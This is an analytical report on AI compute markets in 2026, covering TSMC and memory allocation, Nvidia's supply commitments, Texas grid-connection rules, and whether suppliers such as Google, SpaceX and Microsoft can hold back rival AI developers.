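The simplest explanation is that TSMC gives priority to the orders most valuable to it. AI processors are larger than phone processors and need more complicated packaging, so TSMC earns more from each one. AI has also provided most of TSMC's recent growth, while phone sales are barely growing.

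TSMC has less reason than Nvidia to worry about depending on one buyer. Several of Nvidia's largest customers design chips that could replace Nvidia's, whereas Nvidia has no factories and no second foundry that could take over most of its orders. If Google's TPUs take business from Nvidia, TSMC will make the TPUs. TSMC might still prefer several healthy accelerator designers to one, but nothing it has published shows that it limits Nvidia's share of capacity for that reason.

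### Nvidia's share of packaging

Packaging is the clearest case of TSMC letting one customer take a very large share. Bajarin reported that Nvidia had secured about 650,000 wafers of CoWoS packaging capacity for 2026, roughly half of the year's output. His supply-chain contacts also told him that Nvidia was getting most of the capacity TSMC kept adding to its plans.

The share depends on how much TSMC can package in total. Bajarin expected TSMC to reach 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Epoch AI uses industry estimates of 90,000 to 110,000. The table assumes that capacity grew steadily through the year.

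| Estimate of capacity | Wafers a month, end of 2025 | Wafers a month, end of 2026 | Output in 2026 | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajarin's, from Epoch AI's midpoint for 2025 | 70,000 | 140,000 | 1.26 million | 52% |
| Epoch AI's high estimate | 75,000 | 110,000 | 1.11 million | 59% |
| Epoch AI's low estimate | 65,000 | 90,000 | 0.93 million | 70% |

Nvidia's share of packaging may be higher than its share of accelerators, because fewer large units fit on a wafer. Even by the lowest figure, AMD, Google, Amazon and every other designer shared less than half of the capacity.

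In 2023, when packaging was the main bottleneck, a share like this could have stopped rivals from growing. By March 2026 it mattered less, because wafers had become scarcer. Chiam and colleagues argued that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for processors it could not make. TSMC's packaging work can also go to specialists such as Amkor and SPIL, and Google and Amazon have begun to use EMIB, Intel's method of joining chips.

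Bajarin was less optimistic and expected CoWoS supply to fall 25% to 30% short through 2027. Both views could be right if CoWoS remains short while some designers package their chips elsewhere. Nvidia is paying for packaging lines that will open as late as 2029, so it probably doesn't expect a surplus soon.

### How the memory makers choose

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron first have to divide their capacity between HBM and ordinary memory, which goes into phones, PCs and servers. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, and the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation, HBM4. On Chiam and colleagues' figures, HBM makes up only about 9% of the memory customers want in 2026. Supplying all of that HBM would take between a fifth and somewhat more than a quarter of the wafers.

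For years, memory makers had a clear reason to expand HBM production, because HBM was more profitable than ordinary memory. In 2026, ordinary memory became so expensive that its margins matched or even exceeded those in existing HBM contracts. If a wafer of HBM earns a maker 100 under last year's contract and a wafer of server memory now earns 120, the maker loses 20 by switching the wafer to HBM. A chip designer that wants more HBM then has to offer at least 120 per wafer.

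Chiam and colleagues expected designers to face these higher prices when they negotiated for 2027. In August, Nvidia warned that memory prices were still rising fast, which fits that prediction.

Weak sales of phones and PCs won't free much memory for AI. A 10% fall in consumer device sales would release only about 3% of all memory, and the memory makers have probably already planned for a fall of 10% to 15%.

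Each new generation of accelerators needs more HBM. Nvidia's Rubin GPU carries 50% more than the first Blackwell GPUs, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, is due to carry about four times as much as Rubin. Google, Amazon and AMD are also adding memory to their chips. Nvidia could therefore get a larger share of a memory maker's HBM and still be unable to build more GPUs.

Technical requirements also affect how memory is allocated. Nvidia wanted HBM4 running at about 11 gigabits per second per connection, which was hard to produce in volume. In March, SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to that speed than Micron, so Nvidia could not freely switch between suppliers. A designer willing to accept slower memory might have found it easier to buy from Micron.

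The memory makers don't publish how much HBM each customer gets, but they have reason to want contracts that last several years. All three lost money on memory in 2023 after demand slumped, and a new factory can take years to pay for itself. A long contract moves some of that risk to the buyer. OpenAI's 2025 letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix did not move that risk, because they left OpenAI free to buy nothing.

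Nvidia has made firmer commitments. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026), a Korean news agency report, attributed most of Nvidia's $279 billion in supply commitments to long-term contracts with the three memory makers. On Nvidia's August call, Kress said the company was working closely with all three to add the capacity it needed. This is consistent with the makers favouring customers that accept long obligations, but it is not evidence that they hold back supply to keep Nvidia from becoming too large.

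### Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion three months later, according to Fortune (2026). The table shows them up to October 2026.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Increase in the quarter | Nvidia's revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | | $57.0 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $44.9 billion | $68.1 billion |
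| April 2026 | $119 billion | $24 billion | $81.6 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $160 billion | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $111 billion | $115.8 billion |

Memory accounted for most of the jump in the July quarter. The entire world market for HBM was worth about $35 billion in 2025, according to the estimates Epoch AI uses. The new commitments covered several years and probably included ordinary memory as well, so they do not mean that Nvidia reserved several times the world's HBM. Nvidia's newest server processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as its predecessor. Memory prices had also risen steeply, which made the same order a larger commitment.

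Nvidia does not appear to have reserved more than it plans to use. In August, its growth and margin forecasts and analysts' revenue estimates implied that it would spend about $255 billion making its products between then and January 2028. Its supply commitments for that period were $179 billion, about 70% of that amount.

Nvidia's expected production costs also exceed the October total of $390 billion in commitments. If sales reach its forecast for fiscal 2028 and then merely stay level for a year, production will cost about $445 billion by January 2029. This assumes that customers keep buying as Nvidia expects.

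Several headlines have confused these commitments with Nvidia's other promises. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gave a figure that matches everything in Nvidia's August tables added together:

- $279 billion for supply and manufacturing capacity
- $87 billion for cloud services, data-centre leases, shares in other companies and equipment for its own use
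- $56 billion for agreements with AI clouds and for leases it expects to pass on to other companies
- $108.5 billion in guarantees of customers' leases

Only the last item consists of guarantees. Supply commitments rose by $160 billion in one quarter, not by nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars, as the same headline said. Memory was the main part of that rise. The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* treated it as the whole rise, which Nvidia did not say.

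The $530 billion total from August and the $540 billion that Shilov reported in November for suppliers and customers together probably cover different things, because supply commitments alone grew by $111 billion between the two months. Supply, customer agreements and guarantees add up to about $444 billion for August, which is probably the better figure to compare with November's total. In both months, the supply commitments affect rival chip designers most directly.

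### Does Nvidia starve its rivals or pay for new capacity?

Suppose a supplier can make 100 substrates, and Nvidia buys 50 of them. If Nvidia reserves another 20 from the same factory, other chip designers are left with 30. If Nvidia instead pays for a new line that makes 20 more for itself, the others still have 50. Their share falls from 50% to 42%, but they can make as many chips as before.

The new line could still hurt Nvidia's rivals if the supplier would have built part of it anyway. If the supplier had planned to add 10 substrates for anyone to buy, the rivals could have had up to 60. By reserving the whole line, Nvidia leaves them with up to 10 fewer.

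Nvidia's deals for substrates, packaging and testing mostly add capacity. In October 2026 it made agreements with six suppliers. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) described them as covering nearly every stage of Nvidia's supply chain. Nvidia said the plans would raise substrate capacity to 2.5 times its current level over three years and double testing capacity between 2026 and 2027. It announced more agreements in November.

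| Supplier | What it is adding | Nvidia's part | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinsus | Substrate capacity for Nvidia, growing by more than 3.5 times | Multi-year agreement | Production from late 2027, full capacity planned for the third quarter of 2028 |
| Amkor | Advanced packaging in Arizona and South Korea | Agreements worth nearly $3 billion, including advance payments | Agreed in July and October 2026 |
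| SPIL | Advanced packaging in Taiwan reserved for Nvidia | Multibillion-dollar funding | By mid-2029 |

These suppliers are smaller than TSMC and might not have risked expanding so much without Nvidia's money. But Kinsus and SPIL are setting their new capacity aside for Nvidia, so AMD or Google would gain from it only indirectly, if Nvidia then needed less of the capacity it shares with them. The new lines also need machines and skilled workers that other suppliers could have used.

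Money can't quickly increase the supply of wafers, because a cleanroom takes more than a few months to build. Until about 2028, any extra 3-nanometre wafer that Nvidia gets is one fewer for another customer. So far, those wafers have mostly come at the expense of phone chips rather than other accelerators. Google's TPU volumes were due to rise sharply in 2026, and Amazon was starting to mass-produce Trainium3, while Nvidia was moving to Rubin.

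This may change in 2027. If AI takes 86% of the wafers, little will be left to take from phones and PCs, so more of Nvidia's growth will have to come from wafers that would otherwise go to other AI chips.

Memory is an intermediate case. Its makers are also short of cleanrooms, so in the near term Nvidia's contracts mainly determine who gets the existing supply. Later, those contracts could help pay for new factories. In July, Nvidia had $88 billion of supply commitments due in fiscal 2029, which gives its suppliers a reason to build now.

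Higher memory prices could hurt Nvidia's rivals even if they get all the memory they ask for. Suppose Nvidia makes 75 on an accelerator that sells for 100, while a smaller company makes 20. If the memory in each accelerator becomes 15 more expensive and neither company can raise its price, Nvidia still makes 60, but the smaller company makes 5. Nvidia's costs rise too, so it would not push up memory prices just to hurt its rivals. But it can survive a long period of expensive memory more easily than a company with thin margins.

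Small chip designers are therefore the most exposed. Bajarin wrote that their announced delivery dates were turning out to be only targets, because the largest customer controlled so much of the packaging capacity. Google and Amazon can offer TSMC a decade of large orders and promise SK Hynix billions of dollars, which a start-up cannot do, and they have their own data centres in which to use the chips.

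So the conditions for shutting out rivals seem to hold for some start-ups but not for the largest custom-chip programmes. The evidence on AMD is less clear. AMD secured 3-nanometre wafers early and plans to make the main processor of its next accelerator, the MI400, on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. This should partly protect it from the current shortage, but it still needs packaging and HBM.

### Why this doesn't pick a winning developer

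When Nvidia wins capacity from another chip designer, more GPUs and fewer custom chips get made, but competing AI developers can all try to buy or rent those GPUs. In August, Nvidia said that Amazon would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028, even though Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium. Amazon can rent those GPUs to OpenAI, Anthropic or thousands of smaller companies.

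Anthropic would be well placed to cope if TSMC made fewer TPUs and more Rubin GPUs, because it already runs its models on TPUs, Trainium and GPUs. It could try to rent the Rubin GPUs instead. It might pay more and have to adapt some of its software, but it would not necessarily end up with less compute.

The shift would affect some developers more than others. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. Google pays Broadcom for help with the TPU, but avoids most of Nvidia's margin on the chips it uses itself. If Google had to replace a fifth of its planned TPUs with GPUs, it would probably pay considerably more for the same compute. A developer that already relied on GPUs would see no such increase. Nvidia's reservations of packaging and memory would therefore tend to narrow Google's lead if Google were ahead, but could help a developer that depended on GPUs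 keep a lead.

As a large user of Nvidia's equipment, OpenAI benefits when Nvidia has reserved plenty of wafers and memory. But those reservations could also hold back OpenAI's own accelerator, Jalapeño, which OpenAI compared favourably with Nvidia's Blackwell in August.

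## Can a developer lock up electricity and data-centre sites?

A developer that held most of the data-centre sites with enough power for AI chips could delay its rivals, even if Nvidia sold them all the chips they wanted. A large AI campus needs land, permits, a finished building, a grid connection and enough power plants to supply it. It also needs transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use, and turbines if it burns gas to make its own electricity.

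### How to reserve a site

Land is the cheapest part of a data-centre site to reserve, because a landowner will often accept a small payment for the right to buy later. Permits are harder to reserve because a developer can't buy them.

To get a grid connection, a project applies to the local utility and joins a queue. Engineers then study whether the power lines can carry the extra load and what upgrades they would need. Each place in the queue is tied to one location on the grid, so a developer can't move it from Texas to Ohio. The developer can, however, buy the project that holds the place or rent the finished site.

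A developer can reserve a power plant's output through a long-term contract called a power purchase agreement. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor that Constellation Energy planned to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Such a contract does not secure a grid connection for a data centre, so the developer may be unable to use the power it has bought at a site where the lines are already full.

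A few manufacturers make gas turbines, and they sell places in their production schedules. Customers of GE Vernova, one of the three largest, can pay to reserve a slot before they place a firm order. GE Vernova reported that its orders and reservations together grew from 62 to 83 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported that the total had reached 116 gigawatts by the end of June 2026 and that the company was taking reservations for 2031. This total equals almost six years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year that GE Vernova planned to reach in 2026.

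AI companies compete with utilities worldwide for these slots. In October 2025, hyperscalers together held about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations, according to Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue, reaffirms outlook as orders jump*, so no single hyperscaler could have held more than that.

Transformers and other grid equipment are also slow to arrive. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, put the equipment backlog of GE Vernova's grid-equipment division at $42.2 billion in October, up 60%. That is about 2.7 years of the division's revenue at its latest rate. Hyperscalers have begun to order such equipment directly. According to Utility Dive, they placed $900 million of orders with GE Vernova in roughly the first ten months of 2025, compared with $600 million in all of 2024.

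Developers reserve buildings by signing leases before construction has finished, as OpenAI did in Ohio and Anthropic in Kentucky.

### How much of the queue is real?

Texas publishes unusually detailed figures on requests to connect to its grid. Large users had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, for 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state senators by ERCOT's chief executive, put the total at 474 gigawatts in June 2026, about 90% of it for data centres. ERCOT's customers have never used more than 85.5 gigawatts at once, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.

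Most of these requests are at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reported that projects with no engineering studies made up 321 of the 445.8 gigawatts in the queue in April, or 72%. Only 5.9 gigawatts were running, and another 3.2 had permission to switch on but had not started.

The queue is so long partly because a company can request connections at several sites and build only where it gets approval first. If it needs 1 gigawatt and applies for it at five sites, the queue grows by 5 gigawatts, 4 of which nobody will use. Those requests still take up engineers' time. ERCOT's old process was built for 40 to 50 projects, and ABC13 reported that 225 new requests had slowed it down. So a developer that files speculative requests can delay its rivals without meaning to.

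### How Texas tries to limit hoarding

In June 2026, Texas's regulator approved a process for studying projects of 75 megawatts or more in groups. ERCOT (2026), the state's grid operator, said it was the first in the country to do this for large users, and called the first group Batch Zero.

To enter, a project had to have a qualifying engineering study and submit a computer model of how the site would react to grid disturbances, both by 10 July. If ERCOT still had to decide how much power the project could have, the project then had to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1-gigawatt campus.

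Companies also had to attest that their projects were real. ERCOT planned to check a sample of the projects by asking for land agreements, construction contracts, agreements with the companies that would use the site, and purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times. If a company could not show that its project was eligible, ERCOT would disqualify the project.

The study would then set how much power each project could draw in each year from 2028 to 2032. A campus that asked for 1,000 megawatts might get 300 in 2028, 600 in 2029 and the rest in 2030, once new lines were ready. Its developer would have to time its chip deliveries to match.

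The table shows ERCOT's preliminary sorting of the queue in late July.

| Status | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, with capacity from earlier studies | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, treatment still to be decided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible, amount depends on the new study | 127 | 114 |
| Left out for lack of a computer model | 47 | 20 |
| Left out for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

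The entry rules removed 59% of the requested gigawatts before ERCOT examined any purchase orders. They also favoured early applicants, because the projects in the first row effectively keep the capacity they already had, as ERCOT explained in June.

The deposit would not stop a rich developer from hoarding. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which reportedly runs for five years, works out at roughly $13 billion a year per gigawatt, so the $50 million deposit equals less than two days of that spending. The documents are a bigger obstacle, because a developer hoarding ten sites would need land, equipment orders and builders for all ten.

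But the documents also favour large developers. A property company that has signed OpenAI or Anthropic as a tenant can prove that someone will use the site more easily than one that hopes to find a smaller tenant later. Rules against speculation may therefore push the best sites towards the developers most able to lock them up.

It is not yet clear how well these rules work in Texas. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day (*Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes*, 2026). It also stopped letting new data centres switch on until it had checked them, according to Interconnection.fyi, a newsletter on grid connections. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion.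 ERCOT aims to publish its findings on 10 December.

### Paying for power whether or not you use it

Some utilities instead discourage hoarding by continuing to charge companies for capacity they reserve but don't use. AEP Ohio requires new data centres larger than 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses only 400 must pay for 850. After Ohio's regulator approved these terms in July 2025, requests to the utility fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

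A minimum bill deters speculators, but a leading developer could afford it. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a site drawing one gigawatt all year uses about $0.5 billion of electricity. Paying that much for an empty site would strain a property company, but it would be a minor expense for a developer that spends $13 billion a year on each gigawatt of compute.

Another possibility is to auction grid connections, which Chris Gillet proposed and Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* highlighted. An auction would clear the queue of projects that aren't worth much to their owners, but it would also let the richest developers outbid everyone else.

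### Why power is harder to corner than chips

A buyer that reserved all of TSMC's advanced capacity would leave its rivals with almost no other source of advanced chips, but no utility has a comparable position in electricity. Models can be trained far from the people who use them, so a rival can build wherever there is power. To block a rival that needs only one good site, a developer that reserved every available megawatt in Texas would have to do the same in Ohio, Virginia, Norway and the Persian Gulf.

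Even one state has many sites to buy up. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that by October 2025, companies had proposed 80 projects of more than 1 gigawatt each in Texas. Many will never open, but a developer trying to block its rivals would not know in advance which ones to buy.

Electricity also comes from several technologies. Solar farms and batteries, which don't need turbines, make up about 72% of the 463 gigawatts of generation waiting to connect to the Texas grid. Turbines still matter because solar and batteries can't easily run a data centre through a long cloudy spell without the grid or a gas plant. Gas projects are multiplying too. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026) counted 14 gigawatts of new generation requests in Texas in two weeks, almost all of it gas.

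A developer that can't get a grid connection soon enough can build its own power plant. SpaceX plans a $24 billion data centre at Starbase in Texas with 35 gas turbines that would produce about 750 megawatts (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Each turbine would produce about 21 megawatts, while the largest power-station turbines produce several hundred. A developer that can't get a manufacturing slot for a large turbine can therefore use many small ones, usually at a higher cost per unit of electricity.

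Texas law encourages developers to add power plants rather than take over old ones. If a data centre is built beside a plant that existed before September 2025, ERCOT, the grid operator, can make sure the plant stays available to everyone else in an emergency. This restriction doesn't apply to a data centre built with a new plant. The new plant also leaves existing supply for other developers, though it uses turbines they might have wanted.

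A developer can't hurt rivals much by bidding up the price of electricity. If the price in the example doubled to $120 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of compute would cost another $0.5 billion a year, about 4% more, and the developer would have to pay the higher price too.

### The few sites that are ready now

The same figures suggest that a developer could hurt its rivals by making them wait. A rival loses far more from a year without a gigawatt of compute than from a year of expensive electricity, so it will pay a great deal for one of the few sites that can open at once. Four contracts of 800 megawatts each could have covered the 3.2 gigawatts in Texas that had permission to switch on in April, though some of it was probably already taken. The next large allocation from the grid was not due until 2028.

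A single campus can also be very large compared with a developer's existing capacity. OpenAI's site in Ohio is to supply more than twice the capacity the whole company had in 2025. A competitor whose similar site was connected two years later would have to find the same capacity in smaller pieces or go without.

No developer has taken all the largest early sites. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected five campuses to reach about 1 gigawatt each during 2026: Amazon's in Indiana (built for Anthropic), Microsoft's in Georgia, Meta's in Ohio, OpenAI's in Abilene, and the second Colossus site of xAI (now part of SpaceX). Although Anthropic had the Indiana campus, it has since also rented capacity from a competitor at Colossus, which was already running.

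Local opposition could make these early sites more valuable. New York stopped approving new hyperscale data centres in July 2026. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry.

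A ban on new permits spares a developer that already has one and protects it from later competitors at no cost, which no contract with a utility could do. This may soon happen in Texas. The state had resumed issuing environmental permits by 16 November, and one of the first went to the gas plant for SpaceX's Starbase project. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027, campaigned for a moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. Mesa noted that laws passed in the spring would generally not take effect until September.

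But early applicants can't count on such protection. Abbott's August order also stopped data centres that were ready to switch on, so companies that had signed early and built quickly had to wait with everyone else.

How long a head start lasts depends on how quickly a rival can open another site. In 2024, xAI got its first Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, using an empty factory and gas turbines brought in on trailers. A rival that can find a similar building and get an air permit might lose only a few months. If it needs new transmission lines, or approval from a county that has stopped taking applications, it could lose several years.

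## Can a supplier hold back a leading developer?

A developer with plenty of money and a powered site still depends on the companies that sell it chips or rent it compute. Such a supplier can refuse new orders, deliver late or raise the price when a contract is renewed. If it also builds AI models, it can give its own models the newest chips first. It can also sell only in return for shares in the developer or a promise not to buy from anyone else.

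A refusal is usually legal, because American competition law seldom forces a company to deal with a rival. The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about ski resorts in Aspen, which the Court read narrowly in 2004. The exception concerns a company with monopoly power that ends a profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor. A dominant cloud company would therefore take a greater legal risk by cutting off an existing customer than by turning away a new one.

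It is harder to tell whether a late delivery is deliberate. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers can't get financing. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find the money, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure its building. Neither company sells a rival to Anthropic's model, Claude, so a delay by either would probably mean the supplier had run into trouble. Anthropic would have more reason to suspect a deliberate delay from Google or SpaceX, which do sell rivals.

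### The hold-up problem

A supplier has the most power over a developer that has already built its business around that supplier's chips. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave a well-known account of it in 1978.

Suppose two cloud companies each offer the same amount of compute for 100 a year. A developer picks one and adapts its software to that company's chips. A year later, switching to the other company would cost the developer 20 in engineering and 50 in lost business. Its current supplier can then charge almost 170 for the next year, even though the supplier's costs have not changed and its competitor still charges 100. A developer that expects this may avoid relying on one supplier, even if that supplier has the best chips.

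Shortages make the problem worse. The other cloud company may have nothing to rent, and the supplier can easily replace a developer that leaves.

Developers can protect themselves by settling terms before they commit:

- A fixed price, or a formula tied to costs, prevents a sudden increase.
- A period in which the supplier can't cancel, followed by a long notice period, gives the developer time to find a replacement.
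- A delivery deadline, with a right to leave or pay less if the supplier misses it, makes delay expensive for the supplier.
- A right to particular machines stops the supplier from lending them to its own researchers.

Google got this kind of deadline when it rented about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX in June 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver the GPUs, plus a month's grace. After that, Google could end the agreement or take fewer GPUs for a lower fee.

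A take-or-pay contract guarantees the supplier's income, but it protects the developer's access to compute only to the extent that the supplier promised to provide it. Even a supplier that breaks a strict contract will usually owe the developer money rather than compute, and that money is of little use if there is no compute available to rent.

### When should a competitor refuse to sell?

A supplier that sells its own AI models has another reason to hold back a developer, because it may win the customers that the developer loses. Whether refusing to sell is profitable depends on how easily the developer can find compute elsewhere.

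Suppose Google can earn a profit of 30 by renting a block of compute to a rival, which would use it to take business worth 50 from Google's Gemini models. If the rival could replace 60% of the compute elsewhere, refusing would protect only 20 of Gemini's business, so Google should rent out the block. If the rival could replace only 20%, refusing would protect 40, so Google should refuse. If Google could rent the block to a bank or a drug company for the same profit of 30, refusing the rival would cost Google nothing.

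By this reasoning, a supplier should be least willing to sell to its competitors during a severe shortage, when they have few alternatives and other customers are waiting. Yet in 2026, Google and SpaceX both greatly increased their sales to competitors.

### Why Google sells TPUs to its rivals

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* announced a plan to use up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic expected this to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Anthropic has since signed for several times that capacity.

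Google has also found other buyers. Meta, which develops its own models, agreed to a multibillion-dollar TPU rental in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026). In May, Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced a joint venture to create a separate TPU cloud. Oracle plans to offer Google's eighth-generation TPUs from 2027, which will make it the first major cloud company other than Google to do so.

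OpenAI may be the next developer to buy Google's TPUs. The Information reported the plan in October in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, citing one person familiar with it, but could not learn the terms. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, noted that OpenAI was also advertising for an engineer to lead the work of running its best models on TPUs, for both training and everyday use. OpenAI had rented some TPUs in 2025, but after Nvidia offered it a new deal, OpenAI said it had no current plans to use them.

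Google has several reasons to sell, including money. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. That is about 48 cents of extra operating income for each extra dollar of revenue. The figures cover all of Google's cloud services, but Google's parent, Alphabet, said TPU sales contributed meaningfully to the growth.

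Selling TPUs also helps Google compete with Nvidia. Outside sales spread the cost of designing each generation over more chips and give other companies a reason to write software for TPUs. Large outside orders help Google persuade TSMC to allocate wafers to it, some of which it can use for Gemini.

Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it would bear part of the loss if it damaged the company. But it sells to Meta without owning such a stake, which suggests that its sales don't depend on owning part of the customer.

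Google appears to be selling chips it could have used itself. It was renting GPUs from SpaceX, a competitor, under an agreement that costs $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year, while selling its own chips to other competitors. It could still favour Gemini by giving its own researchers each new generation of TPU first. Google does not publish how it divides its chips, so outsiders can't check.

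### SpaceX can take its compute back

SpaceX says it can take back the computing capacity it leases to Anthropic. When the company announced the deal on 6 May 2026, chief executive Elon Musk said he was willing to lease out the first Colossus data centre because SpaceX had already moved its own training to the second. He added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, as Willison recorded. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not include this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

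SpaceX did not need such a clause, because the contract had a short notice period. Musk said later in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back" if compute became very scarce. The companies then changed the terms. The table follows the account in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at the full rate | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
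| When either side could first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, under two agreements |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and the end of May 2027 |

Anthropic may already depend heavily on this compute. In the third quarter, SpaceX received about $5.0 billion from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That matches what Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the same quarter, which was about half of its total spending on compute and infrastructure. Cape Fear Advisors noticed the match but cautioned that neither company names the other in its filing in connection with these figures. If both figures describe the same contracts, SpaceX, a competitor, supplied about half of Anthropic's compute by cost. Its share by quantity would be smaller because short-term compute is more expensive.

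If SpaceX gives notice in January, Anthropic could lose part of this capacity in early April. Some likely replacements would come too late. TeraWulf's site in Kentucky, for example, should start delivering late in 2027. The chip company AMD plans to supply Anthropic with a first gigawatt of accelerators in the first half of the year, but those could also arrive after April.

SpaceX would also risk losing a lot of revenue. Its largest customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. If that customer is Anthropic and the rest of SpaceX's revenue stays the same, Anthropic's share will approach half once it pays the full $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX told American securities regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. It has found at least one, the AI developer Reflection AI, which agreed to pay $150 million a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection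 AI deal*). SpaceX would need about 20 more customers of that size to replace Anthropic's payments.

SpaceX therefore seems more likely to demand more money than to cut Anthropic off suddenly. In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $8,400 a month for each GPU, while Anthropic's terms at the time worked out to about $3,800. Google may be getting newer machines, but the gap suggests that SpaceX could ask Anthropic for more. Outsiders can't tell whether it already has, because the companies haven't said how many GPUs the new $3.1 billion covers.

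SpaceX had two reasons to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It could earn money from unused capacity shortly before selling shares to the public, and Musk could hurt his archrival, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. When there are several strong developers, a supplier may help one competitor in order to weaken another.

### How Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights

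Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI could then grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build computing capacity for it. If OpenAI wanted 100 units of compute and Microsoft had built 70, OpenAI got 70, even if Oracle had another 30 for rent.

This arrangement gradually loosened. In June 2024, Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI use Oracle's data centres through Microsoft's cloud service. In January 2025, it replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI could rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a more conventional company. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept about 27% of the company.

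Microsoft had good reason to let OpenAI get more compute from other suppliers. It used OpenAI's models in its own products and owned much of the company, so a shortage at OpenAI hurt Microsoft too. It also avoided building all the capacity OpenAI wanted, which would have been very risky if OpenAI's growth had slowed. Microsoft eventually gave up its control over OpenAI's supply in exchange for a large order from OpenAI and a large stake in the company.

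OpenAI has since spread its orders widely, and Microsoft now accounts for only about a third of the value of its known cloud contracts.

### Can a developer protect itself by using several kinds of chip?

Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to Trainium, TPUs or GPUs across several cloud companies. If one supplier raises its price, Anthropic can threaten to move work elsewhere. Liang (2026) made this point about Nvidia in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*.

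Anthropic told investors that the software took "years of significant investment", according to Forlini. Each family of chips has its own programming tools, and engineers have to rewrite and tune the most demanding parts of a model's code for each one. They must also make sure the model behaves the same way on all of them. In September 2025, Anthropic found that three bugs had caused weeks of complaints about Claude's answers. One of the bugs, which affected its TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

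Large developers can afford this work more easily than small ones. Anthropic expects its compute commitments to cost about $70 billion in the 12 months after September. If competition among its suppliers lowered that bill by 2%, Anthropic would save about $1.4 billion, enough to pay 2,800 engineers at an illustrative $500,000 each. The same 2% reduction would save $10 million for a developer that spends $500 million on compute, enough for 20 engineers. The best defence against a powerful supplier may favour companies that are already ahead.

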